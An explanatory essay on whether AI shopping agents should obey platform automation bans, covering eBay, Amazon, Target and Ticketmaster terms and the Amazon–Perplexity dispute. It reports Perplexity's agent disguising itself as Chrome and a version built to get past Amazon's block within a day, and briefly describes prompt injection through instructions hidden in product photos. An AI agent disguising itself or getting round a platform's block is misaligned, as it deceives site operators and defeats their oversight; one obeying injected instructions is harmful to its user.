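# Should AI agents treat platform terms of service as an ethical standard? Self-interested contracts and bans on automation

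## What terms of service are and what their bans on automation say

Terms of service are the standard contract that an online platform sets for all its users. Some companies call it conditions of use or a user agreement. Many contain an automation ban, a clause that forbids using the service through software such as bots without the platform's permission. Platforms aimed the older bans at programs that copy data. More recently, several have extended them to AI agents, systems that can follow a person's instructions to carry out a whole task on a website, such as finding and buying a product.

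Suppose a woman wants a desk lamp that an eBay seller offers at a fixed price, with forty more in stock. She may buy it herself through her eBay account, but to save time she asks an AI agent to buy it with her account and card at the price she has already seen. eBay's user agreement forbids the agent to place that order without eBay's prior permission, even though the seller would receive the same money and the woman the same lamp. One view is that the agent should refuse, because eBay runs the marketplace and may set the conditions of entry. Another is that eBay wrote the clause alone and for its own benefit, and that an AI agent that treats such clauses as ethical rules lets large companies decide its ethics.

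### A contract that one side writes

Lawyers call this kind of agreement an adhesion contract, meaning that one side drafts it and the other must accept all of it or go without. The term comes from France, where in 1901 the jurist Raymond Saleilles described contracts in which "one predominant unilateral will dictates its law to an undetermined multitude", and thought they were more like a law than a meeting of minds. *Llewellyn Slept Here* (Preston and McCann, 2012) recounts how Edwin Patterson brought the term into American legal writing in a 1919 article about life insurance.

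The classic statement in English on standard-form contracts is Friedrich Kessler's 1943 article *Contracts of Adhesion*. Kessler recognized that standard forms are convenient for firms, then considered what is lost when the parties don't bargain. A signature is good evidence that both parties wanted the terms if they negotiated each one. It is much weaker evidence when one party wrote the form and the other could only accept or refuse it, though the law may still treat it as consent.

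None of this makes an adhesion contract unfair by definition. A shop with millions of customers cannot negotiate with each of them, and one legal scholar guessed in 1971 that standard forms already made up more than 99 percent of all contracts. Preston and McCann, who dedicate their article to "contract drafters everywhere who impose terms they would not sign", still accept that such contracts are here to stay. They complain that the limits that once came with these contracts have worn away, and that the internet made things worse. A customer might balk at a thick paper packet, but the terms behind a link can be any length without putting customers off.

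Online, customers accept terms in one of two ways, though whether either binds them morally is a separate question. With a clickwrap contract, the customer clicks something like "I accept". With a browsewrap contract, merely using the site counts as acceptance. Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) treat use as acceptance, and the customer agrees on behalf of everyone in the household who shops through the account. Target's *Terms & Conditions* (2026) also treat use as acceptance, and they count anyone who reaches the site through a robot or similar tool as a user. So a customer who sends an agent to Target's website just to find out whether agents are allowed has, by Target's account, already agreed to the terms.

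The drafter can also change the contract without the other party's consent. Target's changes take effect as soon as they are posted, and Target advises customers to review the terms at every visit. Amazon reserves the right to change its conditions at any time, and on 14 August 2026 it used that right to send most customer disputes to private arbitration instead of court. According to PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* (2026), customers got an email on the day the change took effect, and those who disagreed could only stop using Amazon. The terms an agent read before a purchase last week may therefore have changed.

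### Four automation bans

eBay's clause is the most discussed. Morton (2026), in *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents*, printed the old and new wording side by side. The old version barred robots, spiders, scrapers, data-mining tools and "other automated means" from the service "for any purpose", except with eBay's prior express permission. The new version, which took effect for existing users on 20 February 2026, keeps all of that and adds examples in a parenthesis: "buy-for-me agents, LLM-driven bots" and also "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review". (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind most current agents.)

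The parenthesis changes less than the headlines suggested. A shopping agent was already an automated means of access, and eBay told users that it was clarifying an existing prohibition. The new text removes the excuse that the old one was written without agents in mind. The phrase about human review probably doesn't exempt an agent that fills the basket and leaves the last click to its user, because the phrase qualifies only the last of the three examples, and the main clause still covers automated access of every kind.

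In practice, an agent avoids the ban by getting eBay's permission, but the clause sets no criteria for granting it. In *Ebay joins Amazon in tightening control over AI shopping agents*, the market research firm eMarketer presumed that the ban does not apply to ChatGPT, because eBay had partnered with its maker, OpenAI, to test an agent, but does apply to shopping tools from Amazon and others. eBay revised its agreement again on 28 June 2026, but the changes Morton (2026) lists in *eBay User Agreement Update June 2026* concern livestream selling, shipping and arbitration, not agents.

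Amazon's conditions, by contrast, have a section that allows agents on the site if they follow certain rules. It defines an agent as "any software or service that takes autonomous or semi ..." for a person or entity. An agent must identify itself by name in every request it sends to the site. It may not imitate the speed or pattern of human typing, solve the CAPTCHA puzzles that websites use to tell people from machines, or get around any measure meant to block or limit agents. It must answer truthfully if something on the site asks whether it is a human or a computer, and it must leave if Amazon asks it to. Amazon may limit any agent's access at its "sole discretion", without giving a reason. That wording dates from May 2025, and PPC Land found the section still in place after the August 2026 revision. In February 2026, Amazon announced similar rules for the software its sellers use, and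 these have applied since March 2026.

An older part of the same document is hard to reconcile with the agents section. The licence that Amazon grants its customers excludes "data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools", as well as any collection and use of product listings, descriptions or prices. An agent that compares six kettles before buying one has to collect prices. Amazon does not explain whether the newer section permits this, and an agent that followed both sections to the letter could hardly shop at all.

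Target allows only "Agentic Commerce Agents expressly approved by you and by Target" to act in a customer's account, and forbids all other automated tools. An approved agent can sign in, fill a cart, place orders and start returns, within limits that the customer sets. The customer is responsible for what the agent does and may withdraw its access at any time. Target may also suspend an agent if it suspects fraud, misuse, a breach of policy or a security problem, but it lists no grounds for refusing approval.

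Ticket sellers banned automation long before AI agents could shop. An undated version of Ticketmaster's terms, which opens with a COVID-19 warning, forbids automated software "to search for, reserve, buy, or otherwise obtain tickets". Unlike eBay's clause, it makes no exception for software the company has approved. The terms also set limits that apply to both people and programs. Users may not reload a ticketing page more than once in three seconds, exceed 1,000 pages or 800 reservation requests in a day, or order more tickets than the event's limit. Another clause ties the ban to a purpose by forbidding users to bypass the controls that enforce purchase limits or keep the online queue in order. The *Standard Purchase Policy* of Live Nation, Ticketmaster's parent company, makes the same connection by describing ticket limits as a defence against unfair buying.

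The woman's agent would face different rules under the four sets of terms. At eBay and Target it needs approval first. At Amazon it may shop under its own name until it is told to stop. Ticketmaster's terms don't allow it to buy at all, but the reader can at least work out from the page whom the rule is for.

### Agents and scrapers

eBay presented its new wording as an update to its "anti-scraping prohibition", which puts the woman's agent in the same class as a scraper. A scraper is software that collects data from websites in bulk, usually for its operator and not for a customer of the site. A rival shop's program that copies every lamp price on eBay each night is a scraper. The woman has something else, a user-authorized agent: an AI system that acts in a service on the instructions of a person entitled to use that service.

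In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue that rules made for scrapers should not carry over to such agents. They are philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists who openly want platforms to admit agents by default. Their main argument is that a person who acts through a delegate is using a right she already has, so if she may buy the lamp, her agent may buy it for her. Most earlier bots were not delegates in this sense, because they did things that no human visitor could do. The paper also argues that bots that ignored site owners' wishes were mostly used for price-copying by competitors, data harvesting and nuisance messages, whereas agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that the wealthy already buy from brokers and personal assistants.

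The distinction is sound, but it applies better to uses of software than to programs. Pattison and colleagues grant that an agent can also work at superhuman speed and may do some scraping along the way, such as pulling reviews from many pages when asked for a restaurant. The same agent could buy one lamp and then spend the afternoon checking every lamp on eBay each minute for one that a seller has underpriced. The argument from delegation applies to the purchase, but it applies much less well to the constant checking, since the woman could never have done that by hand.

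Platforms have trouble distinguishing a user from an agent that operates an ordinary browser signed in to that user's account. Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves therefore has a rationale that a flat ban lacks, because a site must be able to recognise a customer's agent to treat it better than a scraper.

Amazon relies on the same distinction for its own software. Its Amzn-User program fetches live web pages to answer customers' questions. Amazon tells website owners that the program might not follow every instruction in robots.txt, the file in which a site lists what automated visitors may read. It says this is because a user can trigger the program's actions. Amazon evidently thinks that a customer's request can change what software may do. But fetching a page is less consequential than spending money from someone's account, so the example does not settle the lamp case.

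### Three ways a clause could matter

An AI agent that encounters a ban on automation could treat it as something it has a duty to obey, as evidence about people's interests, or as a risk to its user.

If the clause creates a duty, the ban alone is enough reason for the agent not to make the purchase. This attitude is deference. People who favour it can base the duty on the customer's agreement, the platform's right to run its own service, or fairness to customers who follow the rule. A deferring agent needs to find out only whether the clause covers the act and whether the platform has given permission, not who profits from the clause.

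Some platform rules would bind an agent even without a contract. For example, Amazon forbids agents to pass themselves off as human, and an honest agent would have reason to follow that rule on a site with no terms at all. Deferring to the terms matters mainly when they are the only reason not to act, as in the lamp example.

An agent that treats a clause banning automation as evidence reads it as a sign that the act may hurt somebody, then asks whom and how badly. This is reasonable because a platform knows things that a visiting agent does not, such as how fraud works on the site, how much traffic the servers can handle, and which sellers suffer when orders fall through. A ban may reflect that knowledge or a wish to keep shoppers looking at advertisements. The Ticketmaster terms are strong evidence of harm to others, because seats are limited and other fans go without when a program takes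 them. eBay's clause is weaker evidence, because it gives no reason and applies equally to a lamp with forty in stock and to the last minute of an auction. It does show what eBay wants, and eBay's interests also matter, though perhaps less than a rule would.

Both sides can accept that shopping through an agent carries a real risk for the customer, though they disagree about duty and evidence. Target may close an account for any reason or none, and Amazon may cancel orders as it sees fit. PPC Land reports that Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over the shopping assistant in Perplexity's browser. In March 2026, it reports, a district court barred the assistant from the password-protected parts of Amazon's store, and Perplexity appealed the order. A customer whose ten-year-old account is closed over a desk lamp loses more than she gains, and an agent that knew of the risk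 and didn't tell her has served her badly.

The difference is easier to see when there is no risk of a penalty. Suppose that eBay would never penalise the woman, and that she knows about the clause and wants the lamp anyway. An agent that cares only about risk buys it. An agent that treats the clause as evidence checks whether the purchase would hurt anyone, finds no other buyer or seller worse off, and probably buys it too, unless it gives great weight to eBay's own losses. An agent that defers to the clause refuses. If the purchase is instead four front-row seats in a sale that opens at ten, the agent that treats the clause as evidence may well refuse too, because other buyers would miss out.

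The two views also treat permission differently. If eBay approves the agent the next morning, the deferring agent places the order. An agent that looks at evidence gives the approval weight only if eBay checked the agent first, for instance to see whether it orders the right item and pays. The clause doesn't promise any such check.

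## The case that automation bans serve platform revenue and should not bind agents

An agent that buys the lamp breaks a rule that the woman accepted when she joined eBay. People who think the agent may do so usually point to money. Their argument has five steps:

1. The platform alone writes the clause.
2. The platform earns more when customers see its advertising, stay within its own pages and leave their data there.
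3. An agent that shops for a customer threatens all of this.
4. The clause therefore follows the platform's gain, not harm to other people.
5. An agent that defers to the clause therefore lets the platform decide what agents may ethically do.

In economics, rent is income that a firm earns from controlling access, beyond what it needs to keep the service running. If the argument is right, the main effect of a ban on agents is to protect that rent. Most of the writers the argument draws on were discussing law or competition, and most do not go as far as its conclusion about an agent's ethics.

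### What the platform earns and what an agent takes away

Amazon's arbitration clause shows how closely a company that writes a contract alone can fit it to its own costs. PPC Land reports that Amazon dropped the clause in 2021, after lawyers filed roughly 75,000 separate arbitration demands on behalf of Echo users. Companies typically pay the filing fees in such cases. The version Amazon brought back in August 2026 groups similar demands into batches, with one set of fees per batch. An Amazon spokesperson said in Claims Journal's *Amazon’s New User Agreement Seeks to Curb Class-Action Suits* (2026) that the company updates its conditions "to better serve our customers". Some customers may get a quicker answer from an arbitrator than from a court, but the batching mainly saves Amazon money.

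Amazon has a large advertising business to protect. It brought in $56 billion in 2024, or 9 percent of total sales, according to Semafor's *Perplexity cries ‘bully’ over Amazon’s legal threats* (2025). PPC Land reports $19.8 billion for the second quarter of 2026 alone, up 26 percent from a year earlier. Many searches on Amazon return "sponsored" products, which sellers have paid to place high on the page. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, by a blogger who used to work at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, calls these placements clutter from the shopper's point of view. Shoppers would be better off if Amazon ranked products by what was likely to suit them.

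Amazon agrees that its pages and its customers' data are valuable, but it describes their value as helping customers find what they need. In a letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) wrote that it had spent billions of dollars on a "carefully curated shopping experience", which draws on reviews, prices, delivery speed and each customer's browsing and shopping history.

FitzGerald (2026), in *Amazon Seeks to Police Emerging AI Agent Market*, a newsletter of the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, says that when software does the shopping, Amazon loses the chance to show paid placements, sell Prime memberships and collect data on the customer. Amazon probably loses less data than this implies. Perplexity's shopping assistant works inside a browser on the customer's own computer, so Amazon still receives requests for its pages and learns what the customer bought and where to send it. But it no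 longer learns which products caught the customer's eye. The advertisements may also still load, but nobody looks at them.

### From the platform's gain to harm

The argument is weakest at its fourth step, because a clause can both bring in money and prevent harm. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) built an economic model of who should control agents that work inside a customer's account. They accept that platforms have good reasons to regulate such agents, which can overload servers, make fraud harder to spot and expose other people's data. They also argue that a broad veto can protect an established platform that controls access to many customers or sellers. Since the same restriction can do both, advertising income figures alone can't show that a ban has nothing to do with harm.

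Supporters of the argument need evidence that the ban covers acts that cost the platform money, whether or not they hurt anyone. The lamp is one example, since eBay's clause covers it even though no other buyer goes without. Another is Amazon's own agent, Buy for Me, which buys from other brands' websites for Amazon's customers. Amazon evidently doesn't think it harmful in itself for software to buy things on a person's behalf. Perplexity compared the situation to a store that lets you hire a personal shopper only if the shopper works for the store, according to Plagiarism Today's *Agentic Browsers Could Ruin the Open Internet* (2025). Competition lawyers call it self-preferencing when a platform favours its own products, here its own agent, over those of rivals. This is suspicious, but Amazon could answer that it knows how its own agent behaves and can't know how other agents will.

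Amazon's letter warns that Perplexity's assistant may not choose the best price or delivery method, but that harm would fall only on the customer who chose the assistant. Educated Guesswork points out that nobody downloads an AI browser and sends it to Amazon by accident. If the woman would rather risk paying two dollars too much for a lamp than spend her evening comparing lamps, it is hard to see why eBay or Amazon should overrule her.

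The security argument for bans is harder to dismiss. A dishonest seller can hide instructions in a product photo, and an agent may mistake them for its user's wishes and buy the wrong thing. There is no complete defence against this attack, called prompt injection. Educated Guesswork treats the danger as real but doubts that it explains Amazon's lawsuit, because ordinary browsers also have serious flaws and simple card fraud is already common. But the losses from fraud can fall on people other than the one who took the risk. The argument that bans serve platform revenue is therefore much more convincing for a well-secured agent buying a lamp than for a poorly secured one with a stored credit card.

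If an agent defers to a platform's terms, the platform decides what the agent may do, and this would be true even if a charity ran the platform. How a company makes its money explains why it would be unwise to give it that power, and suggests how the company will use it.

### The right to choose your own agent

Perplexity made the best-known public statement of this view in November 2025, after Amazon demanded that it keep its Comet browser's assistant out of the Amazon store. Its blog post, *Bullying is Not Innovation*, accused Amazon of caring more about advertisements and "upsells" than about customers (quoted in Digital Commerce 360, 2025). Perplexity argued that easier shopping means more sales, so "Amazon should love this", and inferred that Amazon must be protecting something other than sales. That is a fair guess, though a retailer might also turn down extra sales if it expected them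 to bring more returns and complaints.

Most of the post is about who the software works for. Perplexity wrote that a customer's agent "works for you, not for Perplexity, and certainly not for Amazon". It also denied that companies have any right to discriminate against people because of the AI they choose. On this view, Amazon has no more say over which agent the woman uses than over which friend she asks for advice about lamps.

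The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties non-profit, made a more careful case when Perplexity appealed against the court order restricting its assistant. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), also signed by Mozilla, the AI research group EleutherAI and two other organisations, concerns the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against unauthorized access to computers. EFF objects to a reading of the law that would give companies "veto power" over how people use information that is publicly available on their sites. If a site owner's stated wishes were enough to make a tool illegal, EFF argues, a site could forbid password managers or the screen readers that blind people use to browse. Facebook tried something similar in 2020, when it threatened the developers of the Friendly Social Browser under anti-hacking laws because their software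 changed how Facebook looked to its users. In August 2026 the appeals court lifted the order against Perplexity, writing that a ban "would impair consumer choice", as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reported.

EFF was writing about crime, and many acts are wrong without being crimes, so someone could accept the whole brief and still think the woman's agent ought to respect eBay's terms. But the screen reader example also bears on the moral question. Very few people would say that a blind man does wrong when he uses a screen reader on a site whose terms ban automated tools. If he doesn't, a ban in the terms isn't always enough reason to stop using a tool. The example doesn't settle the lamp case, since a screen reader spends no money and a site owner would have trouble naming anyone it hurts.

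Browser developers, who have long called a browser a "user agent", reach a similar view. Educated Guesswork takes the term to mean that a browser should serve the person who uses it, even when a website's owner would prefer otherwise. People already block advertisements, translate pages and change fonts without the site's permission. Educated Guesswork sees an AI agent as another such browser feature, and warns that site owners could write terms against ad blockers like those Amazon has written against agents.

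An older argument comes from defenders of interoperability, which means making one product work with another. EFF calls this adversarial interoperability when it is done without the permission of the company that made the first product. Cheap third-party printer ink is an example. In 2002 the printer company Lexmark argued that copyright let it decide who could refill its toner cartridges, and it lost. The novelist and campaigner Cory Doctorow worries that companies now have better ways to block it. In *IP*, Doctorow (2020) counted "enforceable terms of service" among the legal barriers that make it ruinously risky to improve on a dominant firm's software without its consent.

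The printer comparison is imperfect because Lexmark's customers owned their printers, while the woman doesn't own eBay's servers. An agent that rearranges a page on her screen is like the refilled cartridge, because she owns the screen. An agent that places an order uses eBay's servers, but so does the woman when she clicks the button herself.

### What deference would let a platform do

People who hold this view often argue that if agents treat terms of service as an ethical standard, a company can change that standard by editing its terms. Companies usually give customers several weeks' notice of new terms, as Vimal (2026) observed, but Amazon gave none in August. In *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, Boulos (2025) describes how Salesforce, which owns the workplace chat service Slack, changed its terms to stop AI search tools such as Glean from using Slack data. Suppose an employee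 had asked such an agent to find last month's budget discussion in her own team's messages. An agent that deferred to the terms would have judged the request innocent before the change and wrong after it, even though the messages and the people who could read them were the same.

A quick change makes sense in some settings. A homeowner can invite guests at noon and ask them to leave at one, and a guest who stays is in the wrong even though nothing about the house has changed. The Slack example is troubling only if a platform lacks a homeowner's authority over what its customers do with their own accounts and messages.

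A platform could also trade exemptions for something it wants. Amazon's terms would let it refuse Perplexity even if Perplexity followed every rule. FitzGerald notes that Amazon has signed a $38 billion cloud deal with OpenAI and invested $8 billion in Anthropic, whose models power Buy for Me. Amazon's chief executive has told investors that the company is "having conversations" with makers of shopping agents, The Decoder reports. This shows that Amazon has favours to exchange, though not that it has sold anyone an exemption. A platform could also ask for something other than money in return. According to the think tank AEI, Shopify, which provides software for online shops, requires a human review step from agents that buy things and steers their developers towards its own checkout technology. Although the review protects shoppers from mistaken orders, the checkout brings Shopify business.

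If agents should defer to platform terms, then buying the lamp is right for an agent whose developer has a partnership with the platform and wrong for an identical agent whose developer doesn't. A defender of deference can reply that guest lists also make the same act acceptable for one person and not for another. But most people would want to know a guest list's purpose before treating it as an ethical standard.

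The third consequence costs shoppers money. A platform can forbid agents to compare its prices with a rival's or to help a customer leave. Amazon's licence excludes the collection of its prices, and Rufus, the shopping assistant on its own site, tells customers only about products that Amazon sells, according to EFF. If the woman's agent deferred to these terms, it might be unable to tell her about a cheaper lamp in another shop, because it would have to collect prices to find out, though she could still compare the lamps herself in two browser windows.

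EFF cites an estimate that when airlines such as Southwest undermined fare-comparison services, they could raise prices, sometimes by more than 20 percent, and travellers paid an extra $7.3 billion a year. The estimate comes from a 2021 law review article on competition and the CFAA, and it concerns services that gather fares in bulk, not agents that shop for one person. It is still good evidence that a company can gain a great deal by making its prices hard to compare. EFF also cites a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, whose reporters wrote software that posed as an ordinary Amazon customer and found that Amazon's algorithm was hiding the best deals from many shoppers. An agent loyal to the customer might notice that deals were being hidden, but a clause against collecting prices would make this less likely.

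Few defenders of deference to platform terms would want an agent to obey every clause. They could make an exception for terms that require wrongdoing, such as lying to the customer. A ban on price comparison doesn't require wrongdoing, because the agent can tell the customer that it won't compare prices and let her compare them herself. But if they also exempt clauses that cost customers a lot of money, they are judging those clauses by their effects, as their opponents do.

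### A selfish motive does not make a rule wrong

eBay's ban on agents might be a good rule even if its lawyers wrote it purely to protect the company's income. The genetic fallacy is the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from, without looking at its merits, and people can make the same mistake with rules. A restaurant owner may make the cooks wash their hands only because he is afraid of a lawsuit, but they should still wash them. Ticketmaster may limit how many seats one buyer can take because angry fans are bad for business, but the limit still leaves seats for other people.

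The argument therefore fails if it goes straight from eBay's motive to the conclusion that an agent may ignore the clause. A more modest version survives, which is that one-sided drafting and a selfish motive don't refute a clause but do remove the presumption in its favour. The source of a statement matters when you are asked to take it on trust. A used-car dealer's commission doesn't make the car unsound, but it is a good reason to inspect it. An agent that defers to the clause without further thought is like a buyer who takes the dealer's word for the car's condition.

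People can have reason to trust a rule because those who must follow it had a say in making it, as when a club votes on its rules. The woman had no say in eBay's agreement, and neither did the other buyers and sellers whom an agent might affect. Competition partly makes up for this, because a marketplace that let bots ruin its auctions would lose customers. That is some reason to trust a clause whose benefits customers can see. There is much less reason to trust a ban on price comparison, since customers rarely find out what they would have saved.

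Without the presumption in the clause's favour, the agent can treat the clause only as evidence, but it has no reason yet to presume against it. Pattison and colleagues do want a strong presumption against blocking a user's agent, but they base it on the user's right to delegate rather than on the platform's motives.

This reply works against people who trust the clause as a guide to harm, but not against those who think eBay may set conditions for any reason it likes, as a homeowner may turn a visitor away out of spite. Critics of the bans usually answer the second group by saying that eBay has already let the woman in. Zhang and Xu describe the clause as a rule about how she uses a right she already has, by hand or through software. That narrows the platform's claim but doesn't show that it is wrong, because hosts set rules about how guests behave as well as about who comes in.

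Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, proposes a similar shift of presumption in law. Courts would presume that an agent running a user's errand has that user's access rights, and the platform would have to show that the agent's developer was using the visit for its own ends. But Wu limits the proposal to the CFAA. Platforms could still close customers' accounts or sue for breach of contract, so the presumption would protect the developer from a hacking claim without voiding eBay's clause.

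### The advocates' own interests

The people who make this case most loudly often stand to gain from it. Perplexity's assistant is worth much less if it can't shop at the largest online store. Lee (2025), in *A Besieged Perplexity Is Becoming AI’s Pit Bull*, describes with some scepticism how the company presents itself as "something of a freedom fighter for the open web". Boulos heads policy at Imbue, which builds tools for AI agents. Among the organisations that signed EFF's brief, Mozilla makes a browser, and the Alliance for Responsible Data Collection has business members. EFF itself is a non-profit that has long opposed broad computer-crime laws, so its position is harder to attribute to financial interest.

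Dismissing the argument for this reason would again be the genetic fallacy. But the advocates have to accept the test they apply to eBay, and Perplexity's word is not enough to establish that its agent works only for the customer. FitzGerald, who wants Amazon to open its store to rival agents, warns that their makers could also come to depend on advertising and paid recommendations. The woman's agent might then skip eBay's sponsored lamps but show her other sponsored lamps instead.

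## The case for deferring to the platform's terms

People who think the woman's agent should refuse to buy the lamp can agree that eBay wrote its clause for its own benefit. Restaurants, gyms and newspapers also write most of their rules for their own benefit, and customers usually follow them. The arguments for doing the same online are that eBay owns the service, people expect visitors to be honest, the platform is responsible when something goes wrong, and a written rule is better than a machine's private judgment.

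These considerations differ in how much they require of an agent. A bar may turn away people in trainers, but somebody who turns up in trainers hoping to get in has done nothing wrong. Similarly, eBay could have every right to block agents without every agent having a duty to stay away. Amazon and its allies have mostly argued about what the law lets developers do, so a defender of deference must separately argue that agents ought to follow the terms.

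### The platform owns the service

On the ownership view, a firm that builds and pays for a service may decide how people use it and whom it deals with, without having to give a reason. If this is right, an agent should obey even the silly clauses, because the owner's wish is itself the reason to comply.

News publishers are more sympathetic site owners than Amazon. News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents more than 2,200 American publishers, told the appeals court in the Perplexity case that the right to authorize access "belongs to a site owner, not a user". It argued that a subscriber may send a bot past a paywall only if the publisher and the bot's developer have agreed to it. Its brief cites an estimate that one investigation can require up to $300,000 and six months of a reporter's time. Publishers recover such costs from subscriptions, advertisements and links to shops, which pay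 only when a person clicks and buys. If an agent reads the article and gives its user three sentences, the publisher may earn nothing from the visit, whereas eBay still collects its commission when an agent buys the lamp.

American competition law gives owners considerable support. The best-known statement of it is Scalia's (2004) opinion for the US Supreme Court in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Trinko*. A 1996 statute required Verizon, the established local telephone company in New York State, to share its network with competitors. Competitors complained that Verizon was not filling their customers' orders properly, and regulators penalized it. A law firm that was an AT&T customer then sued, arguing that Verizon had also broken antitrust law. The firm lost because antitrust law generally imposes "no duty to aid competitors" and the Court saw no reason to add an exception.

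*Unilateral Refusals to Deal* (Collins, 2014), a set of teaching materials from Yale Law School, reproduces the Supreme Court's central reasoning against forcing firms to share with rivals. Firms have less incentive to build things they must share, and rivals have less incentive to build when they can use what someone else built. Judges would have to set the price and terms of sharing, which they do badly. Forcing competitors to negotiate could also help them collude. A private trader is therefore generally free to use "his own independent discretion as to parties with whom he will deal", a phrase the Court took from *Colgate* (1919).

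Verizon's competitors, though, wanted parts of its network that it did not offer to the public, at prices based on cost, while the woman's agent wants one lamp at the price everyone pays. Scalia drew a similar contrast with a 1985 case that an Aspen ski company lost after refusing to sell a competitor something it already sold at retail. He put that case at or near the outer limit of liability, so it would be a weak basis for a lawsuit against eBay. But it shows that the Court worries less about forced sharing when the owner already sells the thing to anyone who asks.

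The Court also relied on the fact that regulators were already watching Verizon. No American agency has a comparable duty to make marketplaces admit agents, and Pattison and colleagues say the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency, has very narrow power here. They concede that *Trinko* would probably defeat a lawsuit to force platforms to open, so they ask for new legislation.

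The law limits even a firm's freedom to choose its customers. Creighton and Jacobson (2012) point out that the Court in *Colgate* recognized this freedom only for a firm that did not aim to create or maintain a monopoly. ProMarket, a competition policy publication, describes a later case in which an appeals court declined to apply *Trinko* to a monopolist that had refused to deal with its rival's customers in order to make them deal only with itself. A store that turns away people who use a rival's shopping agent looks a little like that monopolist, although Amazon still lets those people shop without the agent.

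Even if *Trinko* protects eBay completely and no court will make it serve agents, it doesn't follow that an agent does wrong by trying to buy. The ownership argument works only if visitors are obliged to obey any condition an owner posts. Even the law on trespass to computers doesn't go that far. Pattison and colleagues recount that in 2000 eBay won an order against Bidder's Edge, an auction aggregator whose software generated about 1.5 percent of eBay's daily traffic. Three years later Intel lost a similar claim against a man who had sent mass emails to tens of thousands of its employees, because he hadn't damaged or impaired its computers. Server owners have less protection here than landowners, who can sue someone for walking harmlessly across their land.

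### Screen readers, ad blockers and browsers

Defenders of ownership have to account for the blind man who uses a screen reader where the terms ban automated tools. They can say that he has a special claim because he can't use the shop without the software, whereas the woman buying the lamp can click the button herself. That distinction is fair, and it preserves eBay's authority over the lamp sale. But it also means that a customer's need can outweigh an owner's wish, so an agent has to ask how great the need is. A woman with severe arthritis may be able to click through a checkout, but only painfully. Her case falls between the other two, and the terms don't help an agent decide which it is closer to.

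Ad blockers are harder to explain by need, because most people use them for comfort and they cost websites money. Pattison and colleagues note that the law allows them anyway, and argue that a general right of platforms to control how people view their pages "sits uneasily" with that. But Educated Guesswork mentions that the German publisher Axel Springer sued Eyeo, which makes ad-blocking software, on a copyright-related theory. Many people would say that a newspaper may refuse to show its articles to a reader with an ad blocker, but that the reader did nothing wrong by arriving with one and had no duty to turn it off.

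The choice of browser is an easier case. If a bank builds a website that works only in Chrome, a customer who opens it in Firefox hasn't wronged the bank. Pattison and colleagues think the choice to use an agent should be treated as equally neutral. One objection is that browsers display pages while agents make decisions, and an agent told to "find me something nice for the desk" does decide a lot. But the woman chose the lamp and saw the price before she asked for help, so her agent is close to a browser that fills in a form.

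Publishers don't treat a site owner's wishes as final either. News/Media Alliance defends reporters who scrape public websites to gather news, even though many sites forbid scraping. It also accepts that courts have "rightly been skeptical" of owners who use terms of service to limit otherwise authorized access. It was discussing the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so it could still say that breaking such terms is wrong without being a crime, but it would then have to say the same about its own members' reporters when they scrape sites that forbid it.

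### Honest agents and the delivery-app comparison

Amazon's stated case is mostly about honesty. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, an October 2025 letter, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) told Perplexity to stop disguising its Comet browser as Google Chrome, to identify its agent, and to respect Amazon's decisions about what agents do in the store. Amazon's reasoning is that it can watch an agent that identifies itself, restrict it if it harms customers, and talk to its developer about improvements.

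In a public statement on the dispute, Amazon said that outside shopping applications should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions whether or not to participate". It said that food delivery apps already do this with restaurants, as do online travel agencies with airlines. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse and accuses Perplexity of misleading a court* that Amazon used almost the same words in September 2026 about Muse, Meta's AI assistant, which it had just blocked.

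A delivery app should ask a restaurant before delivering its food. Customers blame the restaurant if the soup arrives cold, so the restaurant deserves a say in who carries it. The comparison fits an earlier Perplexity product fairly well. Kaba describes how, in 2024, a feature called "Buy with Pro" placed customers' orders through a small number of Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. This made Perplexity an intermediary between Amazon and the customers, who could have trouble returning items.

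Perplexity's agent, Comet, works inside the customer's own account, so Amazon deals with her directly if she returns something. Perplexity therefore prefers to compare Comet with a hired assistant. *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, quotes Perplexity's complaint that Amazon was denying people the right to "hire labor". A restaurant may refuse to appear on a delivery app, but it would be odd for it to refuse to give a customer's dinner to a nephew she sent to collect it.

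The airline comparison helps Amazon even less. EFF lists lawsuits by Southwest Airlines against the fare-search company Farechase and by Ryanair against Booking.com, citing court decisions from 2004 and 2025. Those airlines certainly believed that others needed their consent, but an industry that has litigated the matter for twenty years is poor evidence of an accepted custom.

Amazon's statement also combines two demands, that agents be open about themselves and that they accept a platform's refusal. Critics of the bans largely accept the demand for openness. Pattison and colleagues would require agents to identify themselves and, in return, require platforms to disclose which agents they block and why. On sites that people can visit anonymously, their proposal would let an agent show that someone has authorized it without naming that person.

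However, not every tool should have to identify itself. A screen reader that identified itself would reveal to every shop that its user is probably blind. The case for disclosure is stronger for software that chooses products or spends money, because the shop may need to know whom to contact about a mistake.

What counts as a disguise is also less clear than Amazon suggests. Every browser sends websites a line of text describing itself, and Educated Guesswork explains that these descriptions have been unreliable for years. Chrome's line also mentions Mozilla and Safari, and the browsers Vivaldi and Brave often present themselves as Chrome because some websites treat unfamiliar browsers badly. Copying Chrome's label for that reason is common and rarely deceives anyone about anything important, but getting around a block is different. By Kaba's account, Amazon identified Comet's agent in August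 2025 and put up a barrier, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version designed to get past it.

An agent that identifies itself is easy for a platform to block. If it refuses to accept the block, it will eventually have to pretend to be something else. An honest agent should therefore accept a block aimed at it, even if the platform's reasons are selfish. So requiring agents to be open about their identity supports giving platforms an effective right to block them.

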